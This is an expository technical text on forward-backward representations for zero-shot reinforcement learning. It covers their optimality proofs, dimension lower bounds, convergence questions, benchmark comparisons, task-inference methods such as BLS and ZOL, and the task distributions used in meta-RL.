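Successor features cover only rewards built from features chosen in advance. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) have the agent learn the features too, using only the environment's dynamics. They prove that if training is perfect, their forward-backward (FB) representation yields an optimal policy for every bounded reward, with no planning or further learning.

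### Predicting visits with two functions

The method starts from the successor measure, which is an occupancy measure that begins from a given state and action. For a policy π it is

M(s, a; s′, a′) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′)

where the sum runs over all times t from 0, and the agent starts in s, takes a and then follows π. Touati and Ollivier leave out the factor 1 − γ, so the visits from any starting pair add up to 1/(1 − γ). The value of taking a in s is then

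Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a; s′, a′) r(s′, a′)

which is the occupancy identity again. With 100 states and 4 actions, M is a table of 400 × 400 numbers, and every policy has its own table.

FB replaces these tables with two learned functions, F(s, a, z) and B(s′, a′), which each output d numbers. The task vector z also has d numbers and serves as a label for a policy. The functions must meet two conditions for every z:

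π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z) · z

M_z(s, a; s′, a′) = [F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)] ρ(s′, a′)

Here M_z is the successor measure of π_z, and ρ(s′, a′) is the share of the training data in which the agent takes a′ in s′. F describes where the agent will go from a state, and B describes how it can reach a given state. All policies share B.

When a reward arrives, the agent computes

z_r = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) B(s, a)

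which is the average of reward times B over the data, and follows the policy for z_r. If the only reward is at one state-action pair, z_r is a positive multiple of B at that pair.

In the six-lottery example, rewards depend only on the outcome, so B can be a function of the outcome alone. Suppose the data contain the three outcomes equally often, and B is (1, 0, 0) for outcome A, (0, 1, 0) for outcome B and (0, 0, 1) for outcome C. F for an action is then three times its row of probabilities, or (2.4, 0.3, 0.3) for "favours A". The reward (0, 0, 1) gives z_r = (0, 0, 1/3). F · z_r is then 0.8 for "favours C", 0.5 for the two "splits" actions that can reach C, and at most 0.1 for the rest, so the agent picks "favours C". F doesn't depend on z here because there is only one decision to make.

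### Why the policy is optimal

Take any reward r and any z. Multiply both sides of the second condition by r(s′, a′) and sum over all pairs. The left-hand side becomes the value of π_z under r. On the right-hand side, F comes out of the sum, and what remains is z_r. So

value of π_z under r = F(s, a, z) · z_r

Now let z be z_r. The value becomes F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, which the policy for z_r maximises in each state. The policy therefore takes the action with the highest value, given that it follows the same policy afterwards. This is Bellman's condition for optimality, so the policy is optimal for r.

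Although z_r is a weighted sum, the policy can depend on the reward in complicated ways. To send an agent to the nearer of two goals, Touati and Ollivier add the goals' B vectors. F takes the combined task vector as an input and can adapt to it, whereas adding the optimal value functions of the two separate tasks would give the wrong values. In their mazes and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent went to the nearer goal.

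The two conditions are circular, since F has to predict the visits of a policy that F itself defines. Touati and Ollivier show that a solution exists in any finite environment if d equals the number of state-action pairs and the data contain all of them. Each pair gets its own component of B, as in the lottery example, so every z corresponds to exactly one reward. For each z, F lists the successor measure of an optimal policy for that reward, divided by ρ. This meets both conditions, but it requires solving every possible task in advance, so it does not show whether an agent can learn such a solution.

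### The training loss

The successor measure satisfies the same kind of rule as successor features: the expected visits from now on equal the current visit plus γ times the expected visits from the next step on. Training pushes F · B to obey this rule. For each update, the agent picks a random z and a recorded transition from (s, a) to s₁. It then chooses a next action a₁ with π_z and draws an unrelated pair (s′, a′) from the data. The loss is the average of

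½ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) − γ F̄(s₁, a₁, z) · B̄(s′, a′)]² − F(s, a, z) · B(s, a)

The squared term compares predicted visits to (s′, a′) from the current pair with γ times the predicted visits from the next pair. The bars mark slowly changing copies of F and B, which the agent treats as constants during the update.

The last term accounts for the current visit by raising the prediction that an agent at (s, a) visits (s, a). Without it, setting F and B to zero would bring the loss to zero. The term lets every transition contribute to learning, whereas a more obvious method would count a visit only when the unrelated pair happened to equal the current one, which almost never happens in a continuous space.

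A separate penalty keeps the components of B uncorrelated and equal in scale. Without it, the scales of F and B could drift, because doubling one and halving the other doesn't change any prediction.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that the main loss is, apart from a constant, the squared error between F · B and a target made of the current visit and the discounted next prediction. Because the target includes the agent's own predictions, a low loss doesn't show that F · B is close to the true successor measure.

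### How errors in F and B affect the policy

Suppose F · B only approximates M/ρ. If the absolute error for z = z_r averages at most ε over the data, whatever the starting pair, Touati and Ollivier prove that the policy's value is within

3εR / (1 − γ)

of the optimum in every state, where R is the largest absolute reward.

The agent's estimate of its own policy's value is off by at most εR. This estimate is also the exact optimal value function for a reward that differs from r by at most 2εR at each step. Changing the reward by that much changes the optimal values by at most 2εR/(1 − γ). Adding the two errors gives the bound.

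With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, and the bound on the loss is 300ε. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the largest value, ε must be at most 1/300. Because M/ρ averages 100 over the data, the predictions must be accurate to about one part in 30,000. In a more detailed version of the bound, only predictions made within one step of the optimal path matter, but nobody knows that path during pretraining.

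This kind of error can't become small in a continuous space, because the agent is certain to be at its starting pair at time 0, which creates an infinitely sharp spike in M/ρ. Touati and Ollivier therefore prove a second bound of the same form that only requires F · B to be accurate for smoothly varying rewards. Its R also depends on how steeply the reward changes between nearby states, so the bound is weak for a reward confined to a tiny region.

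If the agent sees the reward only on N sampled pairs, estimating z_r adds an error that scales as √(d/N), so a large d can hurt when labels are scarce. With an exact representation, the agent would behave optimally for a reward that is zero everywhere except at the sampled pairs, whereas a small d forces it to generalise. The samples must come from the same distribution as the training data, or the agent has to correct for the difference.

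### How many numbers "all rewards" requires

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact factorization needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. The construction above achieves this minimum for finite environments.

The proof compares the ranks of matrices, but there is also a direct explanation. A policy's value function determines the reward, because the reward for each state-action pair is its value minus γ times the expected value at the next step. Two different rewards therefore never give a policy the same values. With exact FB, two rewards with the same task vector would have the same policy and the same values, so every reward needs its own task vector. The task vector is a weighted average computed from the reward's |S| × |A| numbers, and if it had fewer entries than that, some rewards would share a task vector.

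With 100 states and 4 actions, d must be at least 400. For the 10-by-10 black-and-white pictures considered earlier, d must exceed 10³⁰, and in continuous spaces no finite d is enough. Zheng and colleagues set d to 50 or 128 in their benchmark tests.

With a smaller d, some nonzero rewards have a task vector of zero, and the agent predicts that their value is 0 everywhere. Zheng and colleagues conclude that errors in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large. This conclusion relies on rewards having no upper limit, because scaling up such a reward scales up its true value while the prediction stays at 0. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is bounded but can still ruin the policy.

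For example, suppose B has only two components in the six-lottery example, with values (1, 0) for outcome A, (0, 1) for outcome B and (0, 0) for outcome C. The reward (0, 0, 1) gives z_r = 0, so all six actions tie. If the agent picks "splits A and B", it earns 0, although "favours C" would earn 0.8. A better tie-breaking rule wouldn't solve the problem, because under the reward (0.01, 0.01, 1) there is no such tie. There, z_r reflects only the small rewards for A and B, so the agent picks "splits A and B" and earns 0.01 instead of 0.802.

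According to Touati and Ollivier, for any fixed B and the F that best matches it, the agent's policy is optimal for the weighted sum of B's components that is closest to the reward in the least-squares sense. FB therefore covers the same rewards as successor features that use B as the features, and in both methods the rest of the reward doesn't affect the policy.

### Wrong values with the right policy

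A large value error doesn't always cause regret. If a reward is a million everywhere and its task vector is zero, the predicted values are badly wrong, but every policy is optimal. So an agent that only has to find optimal policies might need fewer numbers than one that has to predict exact values.

A short argument, which neither paper gives, shows how many dimensions can be saved. If a reward has a task vector of zero, so does its negative, and the agent uses the same policy for both. A policy can be optimal for a reward and its negative only if all policies are equally good. Such rewards form a space of dimension |S|, because the value of each state determines the reward. Only these rewards can safely have a task vector of zero, so d must be at least |S| × |A| − |S|. With 100 states and 4 actions, this lower bound is 300, compared with |S| × |A| = 400.

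In the lotteries, where only the outcome matters, all actions are equally good only when the reward is constant. The right two numbers can therefore be enough. The table compares four versions of B, each with the best possible F, and assumes that the six actions are equally frequent in the data, as are the three outcomes. The third column gives the squared error in predicting the outcomes of the six actions, as a share of the total. The last column gives the largest regret over all rewards between 0 and 1 if the agent breaks ties badly.

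| What B keeps | d | Prediction error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| A and B, ignoring C | 2 | 33% | 0.8 |
| A constant, and whether the outcome is C | 2 | 21% | 0.7 |
| Only differences between outcomes | 2 | 57% | 0 |

The version in the last row gives an optimal policy for every reward, but it has the largest prediction error. The training loss favours the third row, which has the lowest error possible with two components. Every action's probabilities sum to one, so a constant component captures this shared part well but doesn't help the agent choose between actions.

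Touati and Ollivier propose a variant that avoids this problem. It adds a term to F · B that can depend on the current state, the task vector and the destination, but not on the current action. This term represents what the actions have in common, so F · B only has to represent their differences. Two components then give exact predictions for the lotteries, but in general the agent still needs at least |S| × |A| − |S| components, by the argument above.

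### Whether the lost rewards matter

Touati and Ollivier accept that compression loses information about the reward, but they argue that a small d can be enough for the rewards people are likely to choose.

One of Touati and Ollivier's examples is a ring of states in which the agent can step left, step right or stay put. If the ring is a clock with twelve positions, B can be the two coordinates of each position on the clock face, and F the coordinates of the position that an action leads to. To reach 3 o'clock from 1 o'clock, the agent steps clockwise, because that action scores 0.87, compared with 0.5 for staying and 0 for a step anticlockwise. Choosing the highest-scoring action gives the shortest route to any target, so d = 2 is enough for any single goal, however many positions the ring has. It isn't enough for every reward. If 12 o'clock and 6 o'clock are equally rewarding, for example,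 their vectors cancel and z_r is zero. Touati and Ollivier also note that they can't show that training would find this solution.

For other rewards, training should preserve broad patterns before fine details. The best approximation with d components keeps the largest patterns in the successor measure, which tend to change slowly as the agent moves. Results in a four-room maze fit this expectation. With d = 25, the predicted values were blurred and the agent often stopped right next to its goal, while with d = 75 the values were much sharper.

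This defence assumes that the later reward varies smoothly, or that the agent can't exploit the lost details. Suppose the reward alternates between 1 and −1 from one cell of a corridor to the next. An agent that keeps walking earns about zero on average, whether or not it ignores the pattern. An agent that can stand still could earn 1 at every step by staying on a good cell, but if it ignores the pattern, it might stay on a bad one.

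The defence also assumes that training keeps the smooth patterns. Touati and Ollivier say they have no rigorous result on this. All policies share one B, and the loss doesn't involve the optimal policies for rewards not yet chosen. In effect, the choice of which rewards to merge is a prior over tasks.

A designer who knows what the reward will depend on can reduce the number of components needed. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier made B a function of the player's position only, while F still used the full screen. There are 148 reachable positions, so 148 components are enough in principle for every reward that depends only on position, linear or not. To cover the same rewards with successor features, the designer would have to supply a separate feature for each position.

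### Why convergence remains an open question

Even with enough components, training might not reach an exact solution. For a single fixed policy, repeatedly applying the rule for expected visits makes the predictions converge to the only set that satisfies it. This is because the rule is a contraction, meaning that each application reduces the distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times what it was. This argument doesn't carry over to FB, because the policy changes whenever F changes.

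Zheng and colleagues prove that the FB version of this operation isn't a contraction. Their proof rotates F and B together, and the simplest case is to reverse the sign of both. Every product F · B stays the same, so the original and reversed versions make identical predictions. But for the same z, the agent in the reversed version maximises −F · z, so it picks the action the original ranks worst. The next update then gives the two versions different predictions, so the distance between their predictions grows from zero.

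This rules out the standard proof of convergence, but it doesn't show that training fails. Zheng and colleagues say so and leave convergence as an open problem. The counterexample keeps z fixed while rotating F and B. If z also changes sign, the policies and predictions stay the same, so a proof that accounts for this symmetry might still succeed.

They also tested convergence in an environment with three states and three actions. In the starting state, one action keeps the agent there and the other two lead to different absorbing states. They set d to 9, the number of state-action pairs, so that an exact solution existed, and computed the successor measures exactly instead of estimating them from samples. A failure to converge therefore couldn't be due to compression or missing data.

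After 100,000 training steps, FB's predictions of M/ρ had a squared error of 0.04, averaged over eight runs. Its policies diverged from the optimal ones by an average of 0.01. Zheng and colleagues also multiplied a reward by a positive number and added a constant to check whether the predicted values changed correctly, and found an error of 0.0001.

These errors are small in absolute terms. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the first error is summed over 81 predictions that should average 1, so a typical prediction is off by about 0.02. If the optimal policy is deterministic, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to taking the optimal action about 99% of the time. The errors still count against FB because they stopped shrinking even though an exact solution existed. Part of the error may arise because the agent followed a softmax policy, which usually but not always takes the best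 action, and used different temperatures (degrees of randomness) in training and evaluation.

### One step of policy improvement

Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler method, one-step FB, which removes the circularity by learning the successor measure of only the policy that produced the data. F no longer takes z as an input, and the next action a₁ in the loss comes from the data instead of from π_z, so the regression target is fixed. In the three-state environment, all errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps.

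The agent computes z_r as before and takes the action that maximises F(s, a) · z_r. This product is the value of taking an action once and then following the policy in the data, so the agent makes only one step of policy improvement. This is the same as generalized policy improvement with a single stored policy. Even with an exact one-step representation, the agent can therefore miss the best room in the four-room maze if the policy in the data tends to turn the wrong way at the second junction, whereas an exact FB agent would always reach it.

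An exact one-step FB representation still needs as many components as there are state-action pairs, because the rank condition holds for the successor measure of any single policy. The experiment therefore compares an easier learning problem with a harder one, and doesn't show that one-step FB is better when several steps of improvement are needed. Even so, one-step FB scored higher than FB in eight of ten benchmark domains.

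### Objectives that no reward function expresses

FB's guarantee covers reward functions, under which the return is linear in the occupancy measure. Other goals are nonlinear in the occupancy, such as visiting all outcomes as evenly as possible or matching the visits of a person the agent is imitating. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) study objectives that can be any differentiable function of the occupancy, which they call general utilities.

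Standard FB can miss the best policy for such a goal because it may produce only deterministic policies. Every linear reward has an optimum at a vertex of the occupancy polytope, but other objectives can have their optimum in the interior. In the six-lottery example, suppose the goal is to maximise the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The best single actions are the "splits" actions, with an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. Choosing among all six actions at random makes the outcomes equally likely and raises the entropy to log 3, or 1.10. Bagatella and colleagues give a simpler counterexample with one state and two actions, where the agent should take each action half the time.

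Their method, soft FB, gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, so its policies take every action with some probability but favour those with higher values. In a rescaled version, task vectors fill a ball. The centre corresponds to choosing actions uniformly at random, which is the best policy in the lottery example. Policies become more deterministic towards the surface.

Bagatella and colleagues prove that if the factorization is exact, then for any differentiable objective, some task vector gives a policy as close to optimal as desired. This holds because, with the bonus, every policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is optimal for some reward, and such policies can come arbitrarily close to any other policy.

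The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right task vector. A general utility has no reward to average over the data, so the agent has to try many vectors, estimate the occupancy of each vector's policy, and keep the vector that scores best. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that this search is intractable in general but report that an approximate search works when the task vectors have few dimensions. However, with few dimensions, an exact factorization is impossible in all but the smallest environments.

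## How zero-shot agents perform on tested rewards

An exact forward-backward (FB) factorization is impossible in continuous environments, so researchers use experiments to find out how well zero-shot agents perform there. They pretrain an agent without rewards, give it a few reward functions and measure its returns.

### What a benchmark score measures

Most recent tests use ExORL or OGBench, a newer benchmark with harder tasks in which a robot must cross a maze or rearrange objects to reach a goal. Each domain (one robot in one setting) usually has four or five tasks. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed one-step FB, follow a typical protocol:

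1. Pretrain the agent for a million updates on transitions without rewards, five million of them for ExORL and one million for OGBench.
2. Label another 100,000 transitions with the task's reward, and compute a task vector from them.
3. Run the policy for that task vector for 50 episodes, with no further training, and average the results.

Such a test can refute a guarantee for all rewards but can't establish one. In the six-lottery example, an agent that keeps only the three "favours" actions would get a perfect score on a benchmark of the rewards (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but would still have a regret of 0.1 under (1, 1, 0). Benchmark designers also pick tasks that make sense to people, such as standing or reaching a corner, and these may be easier to represent with a short task vector than an arbitrary reward is.

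A low score is also hard to interpret. Even if the data have no gaps, the features may be unable to express the reward, the agent may have computed the wrong task vector, or it may have learned a poor policy for the right one.

### The first systematic comparison

Early zero-shot agents were tested only a few times, mostly on reaching goals. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) compared FB with successor features on 13 tasks, using several ExORL datasets. Each score was expressed as a percentage of the score of TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the task's reward with the same data. This partly separates the quality of the agent from that of the dataset, since states missing from the data hurt both the zero-shot agent and TD3.

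Successor features are built from state features, and Touati and colleagues tried ten ways of getting these. They included random features, autoencoders (networks that compress a state and reconstruct it), models that predict the next state, models that predict which action led from one state to another, and contrastive learning. Other features, such as Laplacian features, came from the mathematical structure of the transitions. Training Laplacian features minimizes how much each one changes from one state to the next, with a penalty that keeps the features different from each other. They therefore vary slowly across the environment, which suits them to rewards that also vary slowly.

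FB had the best and most consistent scores, reaching 85% of TD3's performance with a good dataset. Laplacian features also did well, but the other successor-feature methods were unreliable. The 85% figure is an average, and TD3 may be far from optimal, so the figure doesn't bound the regret for any reward.

Touati and colleagues call a method truly zero-shot if the agent gets the reward as a formula, and few-shot with zero planning if it gets examples of rewarded states. By this definition, most of the tests described here are few-shot.

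### Ten domains in 2026

Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. Besides FB, one-step FB and Laplacian features, they tested several newer feature learners. HILP maps states to vectors so that the distance between two states reflects how many steps it takes to get from one to the other. ICVF learns features by predicting which states an agent would visit on its way to various goals. TD-JEPA predicts the features of future states under each of the agent's own policies.

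The table gives average scores. The maximum is 1,000 for the first three robots and 250 for the Jaco arm, and the other rows are success rates in percent. The table omits BYOL-γ, which wasn't the best method in any domain.

| Domain | Laplacian | ICVF | HILP | TD-JEPA | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 619 | 393 | 316 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 125 | 187 | 116 | 185 | 271 | 378 |
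| Quadruped | 462 | 546 | 352 | 461 | 246 | 645 |
| Jaco arm | 3 | 23 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Large maze | 9 | 23 | 34 | 14 | 25 | 30 |
| Maze with teleports | 3 | 29 | 19 | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| Single cube | 6 | 13 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Scene with several objects | 4 | 8 | 19 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Single cube, from images | – | – | 8 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| Scene, from images | – | – | 4 | 11 | 13 | 16 |

No method came close to performing reliably on every task, and the best success rate in any goal-reaching domain was 34%. Laplacian features, the safe choice in the earlier comparison, scored lowest or nearly lowest in most domains. One-step FB came within 5% of the best score in five domains. It scored below FB on the walker and in the maze with teleports, and HILP was far better than one-step FB at moving a cube when both methods received the cube's position directly.

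Zheng and colleagues suggest that goal-reaching rewards are difficult for one-step FB because nearly all the reward is at a single point, so the task vector depends on one output of B. HILP and ICVF learn about distances to goals during pretraining, which may give them an advantage.

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 24% in zero-shot performance, while its results section gives one-step FB's average score as 1.4 times that of FB. The 1.4 figure matches the mean of the ten ratios in the table, but without the quadruped and the Jaco arm, that mean falls to about 1.2. The arm's ratio is 2.2 because its score rose from 10 to 22, out of a possible 250.

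The pretrained policies can also be trained further. Zheng and colleagues trained each agent with TD3 for another million steps, using the task's reward. Agents that started from one-step FB learned 40% more efficiently, on average, than those that started from FB. This partly answers the worry that one step of policy improvement isn't enough, since an agent that can train on the task can make the remaining improvements then.

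The reported scores average the last three checkpoints instead of taking the best one, which would give an advantage that a real user wouldn't have. However, several settings were tuned separately for each domain, including two that affect pretraining, and one-step FB is sensitive to these settings. Someone who pretrains an agent before any reward exists has no scores for comparing settings.

### The same method in different papers

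FB's scores differ widely between papers, even on standardised benchmarks. On the same four quadruped tasks, with data from the same exploration algorithm, FB averages 246 in the comparison above and 441 in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*. For the large maze, Zheng and colleagues report a success rate of 25%, *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* reports 68%, and *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 52%. For moving a single cube, the three papers report 2%, 31% and 50%, respectively.

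Different networks, settings or training times may explain some of these gaps, but the gaps are larger than most of the improvements these papers claim for their new methods. Comparisons within one paper are more informative than comparisons across papers, though they still depend on how carefully the researchers tuned each competing method.

### Predicting the next state, without collapse

Some models predict the next state's features, which is much simpler than predicting future visits. These models were among the unreliable methods in the comparison by Touati and colleagues. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* suggests this may be because an agent can make its prediction errors small by giving every state similar features. If all states have the same features, prediction is perfect, but the agent can represent only constant rewards.

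Standard precautions, such as using a slowly updated copy of the network as the prediction target, prevented complete collapse in these experiments, but the features of randomly chosen states still became more alike during training. The paper's method, RLDP, keeps the features uncorrelated and on the same scale by adding a penalty like the one FB applies to B. Even a small penalty stopped the features from becoming more alike. The paper reports that RLDP matches or exceeds the results of more complex feature learners, including on a humanoid.

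### Humanoid agents

A simulated humanoid is a more demanding test. In the version used in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, the agent observes 358 numbers and controls 69. The best-known zero-shot agent for this humanoid is FB-CPR, which Tirinzoni and co-authors introduced in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. Researchers call such agents behavioural foundation models because one pretrained model can follow many kinds of instruction.

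FB-CPR combines FB with recordings of human movement. During pretraining, it pushes its policies towards the states in the recordings, so that the task vectors correspond to human-like skills. The same agent can maximise a reward or imitate a recorded motion. To imitate a motion, at each step it averages B over the next few states in the recording and uses the result as its task vector.

Although the recordings contain no rewards, an agent trained on them will probably do better on rewards that ordinary human movement can earn than on rewards that require strange postures. A guarantee for every reward would have to cover both kinds.

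Tu and colleagues list BFM-Zero, by Yitang Li and co-authors, as another humanoid agent that builds on FB. They also tested FB-CPR on 45 tasks and found that a better way of choosing the task vector improved performance on 42 of them without changing the agent's networks. The largest gains were on crawling and raising the arms. The pretrained agent was therefore already capable of higher scores on these tasks than it usually gets.

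### How least squares picks the wrong task

Successor-feature and FB agents both, in effect, use least squares to fit a weighted sum of their features to the labelled rewards, then act on the fitted reward. When the fit isn't exact, least squares penalizes errors the same way whether the agent should avoid a state or seek it out, and it gives common states more weight than rare ones.

This can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose the lottery agent has two features, a constant and a number that is 1 for outcome A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The reward is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and the labelled data are 2% A, 49% B and 49% C. Because B and C dominate the data, least squares gives the second feature a negative weight. The fitted rewards are about −0.25 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C, so the agent picks "favours B" and gets 0.5, when "favours A" would get 0.85. The same features allow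 the better choice, since any positive weight on the second feature leads to "favours A". Least squares would have found a positive weight if the data had equal shares of A, B and C.

A common fix is to give high rewards more influence. In their FB and one-step FB agents, Zheng and colleagues multiply each labelled reward by a weight proportional to exp(τr), with τ between 3 and 300 depending on the domain. If τ is 10, a state with reward 1 counts almost 300 times as much as one with reward 0.5, instead of twice as much. In the example, this weighting makes the agent choose "favours A".

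But the weighting also changes the task. Suppose the agent represents all three outcomes exactly and the reward is (1, 0.9, 0). The best action is "splits A and B", with a return of 0.95. After weighting with τ = 10, the reward for B is a third of that for A, so the agent picks "favours A" and has a regret of 0.06, where it would have had none without the weighting. The proof that an exact FB agent is optimal for every reward therefore doesn't cover agents that use this weighting.

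### Separating high rewards from low ones

Tu and colleagues start from the result that regret is at most the largest error in the fitted reward multiplied by the total difference between the state visits of the agent's policy and those of the optimal policy. The regret is zero if either factor is zero, so a badly fitted reward does no harm if it leads to the same behaviour as the optimal policy.

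The agent can't compute the optimal policy's visits, because finding that policy is the problem it is trying to solve. Instead, Tu and colleagues assume that it will behave similarly if the fitted reward puts states in roughly the right order. Their method, BLS, divides the labelled states into a high-reward group G and a low-reward group N. It then adjusts the task vector z by gradient descent to reduce

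log Σ exp(−φ(s) · z) + log Σ exp(φ(s) · z) + λR(z)

where φ(s) lists the features of state s, the first sum runs over G and the second over N. The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest ones in N. R(z) is the average squared difference between the new fitted rewards and the least-squares ones, and λ controls how far z may move from the least-squares solution. In the example with 2% A, putting A in G and the other outcomes in N turns the slope the right way if λ is small enough.

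The BLS adjustment takes about a second on a graphics card. On OGBench, it raised the average success rate over five kinds of features from 28.7% to 35.1%. TD-JEPA improved from 32.6% to 45.3%, and FB from 40.8% to 44.8%. With images as input, FB gained less than two percentage points. But in one of the large mazes, FB's success rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. Each figure comes from three training runs.

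HILP agents with BLS succeeded 39.1% of the time, about as often as an agent trained specifically to reach goals and given the goal directly (37.7%). With least squares, the HILP agents succeeded only 31.1% of the time.

Another test varied the number of features while keeping the number of labels fixed. In a medium-sized maze, HILP with least squares succeeded 74% of the time with 50 features but 9% with 500. With BLS, the success rate stayed between 80% and 88%. This fits the earlier point that a long task vector can hurt performance when labels are scarce.

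BLS has no guarantee, and Tu and colleagues describe the link between reward order and behaviour as an empirical observation. BLS can fail in the same way as the exponential weighting. Under the reward (1, 0.9, 0), putting only A in the high group can make the agent favour A instead of splitting between A and B. The best λ also depends on the task. Small values worked for rewards at a few goal states, and large values worked for rewards spread over many states.

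### Weighting states by the policy's own visits

ZOL, the method of *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, judges a task vector by the states its policy would visit. For a candidate z, an FB agent can estimate how much more often that policy visits a state than the data do:

w(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ) W · B(s, a)

where W is the average of F(s₀, a₀, z) over starting states s₀ and the actions a₀ that the policy takes there. The agent multiplies each labelled reward by w, averages the results to estimate the policy's return, and adjusts z to increase that estimate. Several safeguards keep the weights positive and z close to its starting value.

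On ExORL, this raised FB's average score from 592.5 to 627.2, or 6%. On OGBench, it raised the success rate from 45% to 47%. Tu and colleagues found no average gain when they tested ZOL on OGBench (40.2% against FB's 40.8%), although results improved a lot in some domains and worsened a lot in others.

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, may explain why the gains are small. The estimated weight w is a weighted sum of B's components. The part of the reward that least squares leaves out averages to zero over the data when multiplied by any of these components. So apart from the safeguards, the agent gets the same estimate from the true rewards as from the fitted ones. In the example with 2% A, ZOL would still choose "favours B". ZOL can help when the policy learned for a task vector isn't the best one for that task, since the search may find another vector whose policy does better.

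### Rewards that the agent sees only by acting

All of these methods need labelled states. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) considers rewards that nobody can compute in advance, such as a user's direct feedback. The agent then has to visit states to learn their rewards. Acting at random may take a long time to reach the relevant states, but a pretrained agent already has policies for reaching many states. In the six-lottery example, learning the reward for C takes three tries on average with random actions, but only 1.25 with "favours C".

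Their algorithm, USF-UCB, fits a task vector ẑ to the rewards seen so far. At each step, it follows the policy for the z that maximises

ψ(s, z) · ẑ + √β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

where ψ(s, z) are the successor features of that policy from the current state. V is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the states visited so far. The first term is the return that the agent expects, and the second is large for policies that lead to features it has rarely seen. Wang and colleagues' exploration bonus for linear environments has the same form, but here the agent explores to find the reward instead of the transitions.

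Bagot and colleagues tested this in a 9-by-9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards. Averaged over ten random tasks, the agent could follow the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 steps. Labelling all 81 states in advance would take a similar number of samples. The result partly reflects a hand-set schedule that reduced β to zero by step 150. The rewards were also exact weighted sums of the features, so the tests included no rewards that the agent couldn't express. When exploration was its only aim, the agent covered its own features about as fast as one that visited every state in turn, but it skipped states that its features didn't distinguish.

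Evidence from larger environments is less encouraging for two older methods that also adjust the task vector by acting. These are ReLA, the correction method described earlier, and LoLA, which tries out nearby task vectors in short runs. According to *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, this kind of adaptation improved on zero-shot performance by 10% to 40% in earlier work. But when Tu and colleagues gave each method 20 episodes per task on OGBench, ReLA succeeded 20.8% of the time and LoLA 27.7%, compared with 28.7% for least squares without interaction. Goal-reaching rewards may be especially hard for these methods, because an agent that never reaches the goal gets little information about how to change its task vector.

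## The task distributions behind average-case guarantees

An agent that learns its reward by acting needs a rule for exploring. In the grid test just described, the researchers wrote that rule by hand, but an agent can also learn one by practising on many tasks, as in meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL). How well this prepares the agent depends on the tasks it practises, and the same is true of a zero-shot agent that trains on randomly drawn task vectors. Both agents become good on average over some distribution of rewards, whether or not anyone chose that distribution deliberately.

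### Practising how to learn

In meta-RL, a designer normally supplies a distribution of training tasks. The agent acts for a few episodes on a task drawn from this distribution, sees the rewards, and is trained to increase its total reward over those episodes. One method, MAML, trains a network's starting weights so that a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn a new task. Another, RL², trains a network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. On a new task, the network's weights stay fixed and it learns only by updating its memory.

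Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent make up its own training tasks:

1. Train skills with DIAYN. Keep the discriminator D(z | s), which guesses a skill's code z from the state s, and discard the skills.
2. Draw a code z at random and use log D(z | s) as the reward, so that each code defines a task.
3. Train MAML on these tasks.

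In the six-lottery example, the skills that maximise mutual information are the three "favours" actions. The code for "favours A" then has a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 for outcome A and log 0.1 = −2.30 for B and C, which is the reward (1, 0, 0) up to scale and a constant. The agent therefore practises three tasks, each with one outcome that is better than the other two.

### When it is best to practise every goal equally

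Gupta and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, such tasks can be the best preparation for an unknown reward. They assume that transitions are deterministic and that each task gives a reward of 1 if the agent is in a hidden goal state at the last step of an episode, and 0 otherwise. They also assume that the agent follows one fixed exploration policy until it reaches the goal, and returns there in every later episode.

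If the exploration policy ends in goal g with probability ρ(g), the agent needs 1/ρ(g) episodes on average to find it. When the goals have known probabilities p(g), the overall average is

Σ p(g) / ρ(g)

which is smallest when ρ(g) is proportional to the square root of p(g). With two goals of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the agent should try them 75% and 25% of the time, and then needs 1.6 episodes on average. Trying them equally often takes 2 episodes, and so does trying them 90% and 10% of the time.

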